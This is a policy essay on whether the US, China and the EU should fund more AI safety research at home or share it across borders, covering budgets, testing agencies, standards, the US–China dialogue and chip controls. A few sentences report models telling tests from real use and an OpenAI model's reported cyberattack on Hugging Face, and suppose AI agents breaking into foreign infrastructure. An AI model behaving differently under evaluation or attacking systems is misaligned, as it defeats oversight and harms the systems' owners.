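Direct tests of released models avoid the disclosure problem, but they measure the product more than the research behind it. Concordia AI runs a platform that independently evaluates frontier models. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

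Mistral is the only EU developer in the index and came last. It didn't answer the survey and hasn't published a full safety framework, so missing information again explains some of its score. But the Future of Life Institute also found that Mistral's models did poorly on safety benchmarks, which researchers can run without the company's cooperation, and that its leaders consistently played down frontier risks.

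A low grade for one company is weak evidence about safety research in the EU as a whole. In ETO's data, the Technical University of Munich alone has 340 safety articles, more than Microsoft.

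## Arguments for more safety research at home

Advocates give four main reasons for governments to fund more safety research at home: companies spend too little on it, a country that uses advanced AI needs experts who can test it, expertise brings influence over standards, and a rival is increasing its own effort. Each reason depends on a different quantity, and the number of safety papers a country publishes is at best a rough measure of any of these quantities.

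### Why companies might spend too little

Once a developer publishes a safety method, every other developer can use it for free, and one company's use doesn't limit another's. Economists call this kind of good a public good. The company that paid for the research gets only part of the benefit, so it may turn down projects that would be worthwhile for society.

The case for government funding of safety research is stronger for the United States, China or the EU as a whole than for a single small member state, because more of the benefit stays at home. Suppose a project costs $10 million and brings benefits of $4 million to the company running it, $9 million to others in the same country and $20 million to people abroad. The company would lose money, but its government should be willing to pay because the country as a whole would get $13 million in benefits. In a smaller country, the others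 at home might gain only $2 million and people abroad $27 million. That government would refuse to pay because its country would get only $6 million in benefits, although the world would still get $33 million.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. It predicts that companies will do too little exploratory safety research, because others share the benefits and most of the costs come at the start. It describes public grants as essential but suggests that compulsory insurance could also help. If developers had to join an insurer they jointly owned, they would in effect share the cost of safety research, and taxpayers would pay less.

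*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a theoretical model of one company that provides a large language model and several others that build competing products on it. In this model, competition generally leads the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The language model's provider may invest too little, because it isn't fully paid for the value its safety work creates. If this is right, the shortfall in safety investment is mainly among the large model providers, most of which are American or Chinese, and grants to European universities would reduce it only indirectly.

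The argument depends on the gap between how much safety research companies fund and how much would be worth funding, which nobody has measured. Safety research made up about 3% of AI articles in ETO's latest data, but this doesn't measure the gap, since the right share could be 2% or 20%. A country's rank is even less useful, because the United States could publish the most safety research and still underfund it.

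Every country has reasons to fund some safety research of its own, even though its government could save money by reading other countries' papers. If every government did that, there would be few papers to read. A country also needs researchers who can understand a foreign method well enough to adapt it, and some work, such as testing a chatbot's answers in Hungarian, has little value elsewhere. These reasons don't show, however, that the country with the fewest papers should increase its spending the most.

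### The call for one-third of research budgets

The best-known proposal based on this argument is to reserve a minimum share of AI research budgets for safety. Insurance Journal (2023) reported the first version a week before the UK's AI Safety Summit. The final version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, appeared in Science in May 2024. It called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It also suggested prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone develops it.

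The call was addressed to China, the United States and the EU, and its 25 authors included several at American universities, one in Germany and four in China. Three of those four were at Tsinghua University, which later published a Chinese translation. The call is also the most concrete proposal for China and the EU, where proposals that specify an amount of safety funding are hard to find.

The paper's description of one-third as comparable to spending on capabilities is only loosely true. If the other two-thirds all went to capability research, safety would get half as much. The two would be equal only if the last third went to something else, such as applications in medicine. The call also covers a wide range of work, including robustness and methods to reduce bias, so a funder could meet the target under ETO's definition of safety and fall far short of it under Concordia AI's.

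There is little sign that any government or large company has adopted the target. The US government gave CAISI, its AI testing center, $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion, 500 times CAISI's annual funding, for the use of AI in scientific research, although the pledge may cover more than one year (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). In China, two of the Tsinghua authors, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, became leading figures in CnAISDA, a network that represents the country abroad on AI safety but had no budget of its own. The EU's main research programme doesn't report its safety spending separately, so outsiders can't tell whether it has met the target.

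The evidence on companies is indirect. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. A company could weaken such a commitment and still spend more on safety research, but these changes show how little voluntary promises bind developers.

More recent proposals set a minimum for computing power instead of money. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants developers to reserve a minimum share of it for safety research that they conduct openly. The study models whether the extra computing power should come from customers or from capability research. It finds that if much safety progress happens without dedicated computing power, adding more helps relatively little, while slowing capability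 research gives safety researchers more time. A developer could therefore meet the minimum and make little difference to safety.

### Experts who can test the models

The American debate over mandatory testing shows the case for national expertise most clearly. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, thinks private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A government that relies on them may not learn what a model can do in a cyberattack until after the model is released.

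This argument depends on how many qualified people a government can call on and which models they can examine. The number of safety papers a country publishes is a poor measure of both. A country may have thousands of people publishing safety research but few who have a security clearance, know how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and are willing to work for the state. Research experience still matters because testing is becoming harder. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a tester who only follows a checklist may miss dangerous abilities.

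Experts can also do little without access to the models. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reported in May 2026 that only Anthropic's researchers, a few trusted partners and vetted security researchers could use its Claude Mythos model. Hiring more experts would not have let a European or Chinese institute test it. The EU has since gained the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, so extra testers may now be more useful there than in a country without that power.

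Three recent American proposals deal with money, access or both.

| Proposal | Sum or mechanism | Fate so far |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year for CAISI | Won unanimous approval from the House science committee in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million a year for CAISI, 2027–2029 | Sponsors hope to pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 |
| American AI Security Act | Requires developers to let the National Security Agency (NSA) review powerful models before release | Went to two House committees in November 2026 |

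Republican Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the first bill, thinks its $20 million is too little. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the center would need. He also cited a cyberattack by an OpenAI model on the company Hugging Face as a sign of how urgent the center's work had become. Obernolte co-led the drafting of the second bill with Democrat Lori Trahan, and Vedomosti reports that his party hopes to pass it before losing control of the House.

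The third bill, Gottheimer's, would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, so an understaffed testing agency would weaken the law. The current system, set out in a June 2026 executive order, is voluntary.

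The next Congress may be more favourable to AI safety legislation. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on the safety of frontier models, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of those laws uncertain.

Difficulty hiring experts may limit testing more than a lack of money. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI could use more resources, but that the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector. If each employee costs $350,000, as the think tank IFP assumed, $10 million pays for about 29 people and $100 million for about 286. If the center recruited the additional 257 from company safety teams, the country would have no more safety researchers than before. The government would have more people able to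 judge a model independently, which advocates of national expertise want, but companies might do less safety work.

Kratsios proposes bringing in talented people for temporary "tours of duty". *Expert Survey* (2025) recommends direct funding, training more specialists and giving researchers wider access to advanced models. Its respondents counted a research area as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvements. According to the survey, only governments are likely to provide the large, long-term funding needed for some important but less tractable problems, such as supply-chain security.

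ChinaTalk found that China has more people willing to do safety research than paid jobs for them, so more money for independent organisations might increase the number of researchers fairly quickly. State funding alone might do less, because safety teams in the large state-backed institutions have to compete with other projects for resources.

A government can also increase funding for safety research at one agency while cutting it at another. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that the administration asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds some university research on AI safety, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion in 2027. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $100 million would add $90 million, or 1.9% of the proposed cut. If more than 1.9% of the money cut would have gone to safety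 research, total federal spending on safety research would still fall.

### Influence over standards

Safety standards specify what developers should test and how. People who want more influence over these standards argue that the countries whose researchers design the best tests will write the standards, and that everyone else will have to follow them.

In the EU, this argument builds on the AI Act. Companies that change a product to comply with EU law often sell the same version elsewhere, a pattern known as the "Brussels effect". But the Act uses general terms such as "robustness", and somebody has to turn them into measurements. If the EU lacks the experts to do this, it may adopt tests designed by the American companies it is supposed to regulate.

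Dong, a Chinese writer, raises a similar concern in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, describing Beijing as wary of an evaluation system based on the closed models of American companies. The United States wants influence too. The draft Great American AI Act would have federal agencies promote American standards abroad and counter "foreign adversary influence", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft expressly excludes China from cooperation on this work.

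The relevant measure is how much of a country's work ends up in standards and tests that other countries use. No published comparison of China, the United States and the EU measures this. The available examples suggest that it doesn't depend closely on how many papers a country publishes. The UK has about a fifth as many safety articles as the United States in ETO's latest data, but its institute's free testing software is good enough that Shanghai AI Laboratory has used it.

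CnAISDA offers some evidence on whether a country can gain influence through representation alone. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government supports it largely because China wants a part in global discussions. CnAISDA has given several respected experts a more prominent platform, and a speech by Xi Jinping suggests that they may also have influenced China's leaders. But CnAISDA has no research staff of its own, so it depends on its members for any test it proposes abroad.

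A sceptic could reply that markets and laws matter far more than research. The EU has few leading developers, but it can impose conditions on anyone who sells AI there. This is a strong objection to funding papers in the hope of influence. It is a weaker objection to hiring people to write and check tests, because the power to require a test is of little use to a regulator who can't tell a good test from a bad one.

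Pursuing influence can also make a standard less acceptable abroad. Dong points out that when governments cite real risks to shut out a competitor, others find it hard to tell whether the aim is safety or exclusion. A country that funds safety research with the stated aim of national advantage may therefore produce sound tests that its rivals refuse to use.

### A rival's effort as a spur

Tse (2025), in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, argues against a common American view that China doesn't care about AI safety, so the United States need not care either. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, published the article in TIME in August 2025. He pointed out that:

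- Xi had warned of "unprecedented" risks from AI at a Politburo study session
- China's national emergency plan listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks
- regulators had removed more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules
- China had issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years combined
- the number of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year

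Most of this evidence concerns political attention and regulation. Only the last item measures research, and growth in Chinese research doesn't show that China leads. The rest of the field was growing about as fast. The yearly count of safety papers in the 2026 conference study also doubled between 2024 and 2025. The periods and definitions differ, but Chinese researchers may only have kept pace with everyone else.

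This doesn't undermine Tse's main point. His opponents claim that China does almost nothing on AI safety, and a doubling refutes that even though it only matches growth in the rest of the world. But it doesn't show that the United States is falling behind, and the United States is still ahead of China in safety articles, according to ETO's latest figures.

The spur argument also conflicts with the public-good argument. If Chinese researchers publish a useful safety method, American developers can use it, so the US government has less reason to fund similar work. Chinese effort would justify more American effort only for some other reason, for example because it might embarrass American politicians or take away their excuse that caution would hand the lead to a reckless rival. The Carnegie Endowment gives some support to the second reason, arguing that dangerous racing could be reduced if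 the two countries knew more about each other's safety practices. However, it expects both governments to make the most important decisions out of national and political self-interest.

Events in autumn 2026 offer little encouragement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on American developers to slow the pace of frontier AI. On the Trivium China Podcast, the analyst Kendra Schaefer said that the Trump administration rejected the idea partly on the grounds that China was not slowing down. China also rejected a coordinated slowdown, and the state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's letter a "self-serving bid for profit". Schaefer thinks China takes AI risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Slowing development is a much bigger sacrifice than funding research, so this is only a partial test of Tse's argument. Still, evidence of Chinese concern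 had not stopped the administration from citing China as a reason to press ahead.

Rivalry can also increase funding for capabilities. Liu reports that Darío Gil, who leads the US government's Genesis Mission, warned that the country must not fall behind China in AI-enabled science. In March 2026, the Department of Energy announced $293 million for the programme, about 29 times CAISI's yearly budget.

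Even if rivalry increases safety spending, the research may speed up the race. Tse quotes a senior Chinese official, Ding Xuexiang, who compared safety to brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. Suppose better safety methods cut the chance of a serious failure from 2% to 1% per model, but developers respond by releasing 20 models instead of 10. The expected number of failures stays at 0.2. Governments can reduce this risk by favouring work that does little to improve performance, such as tests for dangerous abilities. But a government that wants to beat a rival has a reason to prefer safety research that also improves its models.

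### When a count becomes a target

A government worried about a gap in safety research may set a numerical target, such as matching a rival's share of safety papers. This gives researchers and officials a reason to relabel their work as safety research.

Suppose safety makes up 5% of AI papers in Country G and 2% in Country H, and Country H promises to match Country G's share within a year. Country H's researchers also publish 60 papers a year on making image recognition more accurate in poor light. The next year, they do the same work but describe it as "robustness for trustworthy AI" in 30 of the papers. A classifier that reads titles and abstracts then labels those 30 papers as safety research.

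| | Country G | Country H, before | Country H, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Papers labelled as safety | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Safety's measured share | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Safety papers under the old labels | 50 | 20 | 20 |

Country H has closed the gap without any new safety research. A budget target has the same weakness. A company that spends $100 million of a $900 million AI research budget on safety would need to spend another $200 million to reach one-third. If it already spends $200 million on training its chatbot with human feedback, it can meet the target by reclassifying that work as safety research, without changing what anyone works on.

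The totals would not show whether 30 research teams had really switched to safety or only relabelled their papers, because the number of other papers in Country H falls from 980 to 950 in either case. To find out, someone would have to mix papers from both years, hide their dates, and judge them all by one definition, using their methods and experiments instead of their abstracts.

Some relabelling is honest. Work on image recognition in poor light may have met ETO's definition all along, in which case the original 2% was too low. But the target would still have improved the count without increasing the amount of research.

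Governments could instead set targets for something more specific, such as the number of models that a national institute tests before release. An agency would find it harder to relabel its existing work as a test of a particular model, though it could still rush the tests to meet the target. The prizes suggested alongside the one-third share would not depend on how work is labelled if the funder paid only for a method that passes a test chosen in advance. The funder would need to choose a test that a model could not pass just by being more capable, without being any safer.

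## Arguments for sharing safety research across borders

A government can also respond to a gap in safety research by using work from other countries. On this view, the remedy is to exchange research, because developers can apply published methods from anywhere and access to findings matters more than where they come from.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this view. It reports the results of a conference in Singapore in May 2026, where more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries discussed which safety problems to study first. It says existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. For AI-generated sexual abuse images, for example, it describes the science as fairly mature and lists standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles. If this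 is right, more papers from any country would do little about such incidents.

Sharing safety research across borders might not do much, because some developers had access to safety methods and still didn't use them. Bengio and colleagues therefore also call for stronger incentives and accountability.

### What a country needs to use foreign research

Sharing safety research depends on open publication, people who can apply the results and enough computing power to run the tests. Companies keep much of their safety work private, and few American or European researchers can read papers published only in Chinese. Even a public paper may be of little use without its code or test questions.

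Even if every country shares its findings, the argument for funding safety research nationally as a public good still holds, partly because countries need people who can adapt foreign methods. Computing power matters most for experiments on very large models. A university team can read about such an experiment for free but may be unable to afford to repeat it.

A country may benefit more from training people to apply foreign safety research than from foreign researchers publishing more of it. Suppose foreign researchers produce 100 useful findings in a year and publish 80. The country has people who can apply half of the published findings, and enough computing power to test half of the findings they can apply, so it benefits from 20. If the foreign researchers published all 100, it would benefit from 25. If the country instead trained enough people to apply all 80 published findings, it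 would benefit from 40, even if it could still test only half.

### Which subjects rivals can share

Some safety research is much riskier to share than the rest. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judged possible joint work by four risks:

1. It could make AI systems everywhere more capable.
2. It could improve a rival's systems more than one's own.
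3. It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as power grids or weapons.
4. It could give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues applied these criteria to four areas. Verification means confirming claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Protocols are agreed procedures, including standards for reporting incidents. The other two are shared infrastructure, such as software or computing clusters, and evaluations of what models can do. They concluded that rivals could share work on verification and protocols more easily than work on infrastructure and evaluations.

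To show the contrast, the table applies their reasoning to a common format for reporting AI incidents and to a joint test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

| Risk | Common incident format | Joint cyberattack test |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI everywhere | Low, because it records what both sides already know | Fairly low, though developers may train models to score well on the test |
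| Greater gains for the rival | Low | Higher, because techniques that bring out a model's best performance can also improve it |
| Exposure of secrets | Low if the format leaves out sensitive details | High, because a realistic test may reveal weak points in real networks |
| A chance to do harm | Low, though a state may push for standards that suit its own companies | Higher, because partners may need access to the model and the test systems |

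The risk also varies within each area. Inspectors who verify the number of chips in a data centre could learn about its security systems, while a joint test for biased answers would reveal very little. A government should therefore judge each project separately, even in an area that Bucknall and colleagues consider fairly safe. They did not study the benefits of cooperation in each area, so the easiest subjects to share may not be the most useful ones.

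The Cold War offers a precedent for sharing a narrow safety technology with an enemy. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Many AI safety methods, such as training on human feedback, are harder to share in this way because they also improve the product.

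The Singapore Consensus uses a similar criterion. It looks for "areas of mutual interest", where developers risk little by working together, and compares this cooperation to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information. Its examples of such areas include verification, risk-management standards and some risk evaluations. It also suggests that companies and governments could share their risk thresholds, meaning the test results at which a developer must act.

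The Consensus largely agrees with Bucknall and colleagues, though it is more optimistic about evaluations. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Bengio, Bucknall and Sören Mindermann worked on both and the Consensus cites the earlier paper.

The list of contributors is better evidence that researchers from rival countries can agree on priorities. It includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Two contributors work at China's CAICT, but the list includes nobody from the American center, CAISI. Agreement among these researchers does not commit either government to share anything.

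### How much exchange takes place

The most recent count of joint papers covers AI research as a whole. In *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, written for WIRED, Knight used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to find collaborations between American and Chinese institutions at the 2025 conference.

| NeurIPS | All papers analysed | US–China papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4,497 | 134 | 3.0% |
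| 2025 | 5,290 | 141 | 2.7% |

If the share had stayed at 3.0%, there would have been about 158 joint papers in 2025, 17 more than there were. That difference is too small to show that collaboration is declining. The shares look low partly because they are percentages of all papers, including those with no author in either country. If 2,000 of the 2025 papers had an American author, for example, 7% of those would also have had a Chinese one.

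Nobody has published an equivalent count of joint US–China safety papers. The 2026 conference study found 744 safety papers for 2025, so if 2.7% of them were joint US–China papers, there would be only about 20.

In Bucknall and colleagues' data on safety research, which end before 2023, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American safety researchers and kept that position. But a large majority of American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

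Counts of co-authored papers miss much of the exchange that matters for safety. Llama, Meta's open-weight model, featured in 106 of the Chinese papers in Knight's analysis, and researchers can study open-weight models without an American partner.

Safety institutes have worked together more directly, though mostly without China. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The international network of institutes, which does not include China, ran a pilot test with British and Singaporean software. These examples date from before spring 2025. The American institute has since changed its name and priorities, so the institutes may cooperate less now.

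### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that the talks produced no joint statement or project, and that China used them to object to American controls on AI chips. Six months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

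The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China. That May, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired its first session in September, as United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold another session in November.

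On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Neither announcement commits the two countries to share safety research.

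The dialogue was a separate meeting. United Daily News reported that the two governments had scheduled it for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it went ahead or what it produced. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) proposed in the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices falls between two of Bucknall and colleagues' categories. The governments could compare lists of the risks they test for, which would be close to a protocol. Exchanging test questions, results for particular models or techniques for bringing out hidden abilities would be much more sensitive.

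Some Chinese experts also favour narrow exchanges. AI Safety in China reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation instead. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants both countries to share evaluation methods and incident reports, but says China would not accept a framework that the United States defined alone. An arrangement in which Chinese developers submit to American tests and receive nothing in return would therefore probably fail.

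The incident channel is more modest, but it still depends on details that the governments have not announced. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end. If one country's AI agents accidentally broke into the other's infrastructure, the channel could help persuade the affected government that nobody had ordered an attack. That government would also need evidence, so research on verification could make the channel more useful.

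### The case for holding back

Opponents of exchange worry that joint work could reveal what a country's models can do and where its defences are weak. This objection is strong for joint cyberattack tests but weak for work that researchers will publish anyway, because a rival can read a public paper whether or not its own researchers helped to write it. The added risk comes from what partners gain during the project, such as knowledge of failed approaches, unpublished data or access to a model.

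Another objection is that the leading country has more to lose from sharing. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was at least a year ahead of China and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about AI generally, and his administration still agreed to discuss how to test models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to hold such talks, but considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely.

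A long lead could also help safety. A country 18 months ahead could delay its next model by six months for more testing and still be a year ahead. If sharing research cut the lead to six months, the same delay would erase it. On this argument, the United States should extend its lead before it slows down or shares more.

The argument works only if the leading country would use the time for safety. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", so there is little reason to expect his administration to use a longer lead to slow down for safety. Withholding safety methods also creates risks for the United States. If a Chinese company releases an open-weight model without good safeguards, criminals can use it against Americans, and the company cannot recall downloaded copies.

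### Whether chip controls reduce safety testing

The United States also tightened its chip controls during the dialogue. A rule announced on 16 November requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* explains that the aim is to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

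Chinese critics of chip export controls can argue that the controls harm safety as well as trade, because a laboratory short of chips has less computing power for safety tests. This is plausible, since companies under commercial pressure may prioritize training their next model over testing. But a company's own priorities can also reduce testing, and their effect is easy to confuse with that of a chip shortage.

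Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips and uses 2% of them, or 200, for safety tests. Controls then reduce its supply to 6,000 chips, and it uses only 60 for safety tests. At 2%, it would have used 120. The loss of chips therefore explains 80 of the 140-chip reduction, and the laboratory's decision to halve safety's share explains the other 60. The laboratory could have kept 200 chips on safety tests by raising the share to 3.3%.

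Company records of computing time would be the best evidence. The November rule could provide a useful test, because it should affect companies that relied on data centres in the five countries more than others. If the claim is right, computing time spent on safety tests should fall more at those companies. An outside auditor would need to check the records, because companies that oppose the controls have a reason to exaggerate the damage.

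Published test results are weaker evidence, but they could show whether chip controls explain China's low rate of disclosure. SemiAnalysis's review of Chinese models begins in 2021, before the United States introduced broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. If disclosure was already rare in 2021, the controls cannot be the main reason for the low rate.

The controls might reduce risk overall by slowing the development of dangerous abilities, even if they also reduce safety testing. A shared computing cluster for safety research could ease the shortage without lifting the controls. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that people could use such a cluster for harm if it lacked suitable safeguards, so the United States would want a reliable way to verify what Chinese researchers ran on it.

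### The EU's position between them

The EU does not take part in the US–China dialogue, though its companies and public bodies use models from both countries. Because it has few leading developers of its own, it could benefit greatly from foreign safety research, and sharing its own research would put less frontier technology at risk.

The EU has closer official ties to the United States, its partner in the network of safety institutes, than to China. The Singapore Consensus has contributors from all three, including some from the EU's AI Office and Inria, France's national institute for computing research.

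Gallo and colleagues found that, among EU member states, Germany moved away from China in AI research as a whole, while France and Italy did not. The same may not hold for safety research. Bucknall and colleagues found that China is the main foreign partner of American safety researchers, but they counted each country separately. The 27 EU member states together may well have more joint safety papers with the United States than China has.

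European researchers who work with Chinese partners also face research-security checks. Academics in many countries have to consider whether others could misuse the results and whether their partners have military links. The DFG, Germany's main public research funder, published recommendations on such risks in 2023. These checks make most sense for sensitive subjects such as cyberattack tests. Applying them equally to a joint paper on incident reporting would add delay for little gain in security.

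The AI Office's power to evaluate American and Chinese models gives the EU something to offer in return. The Office could develop test methods that the American and Chinese governments could each use without having to accept them from a rival. It could publish those methods without revealing any model's results, which may include trade secrets. But it would need enough skilled staff and computing power to develop tests that others want to use.
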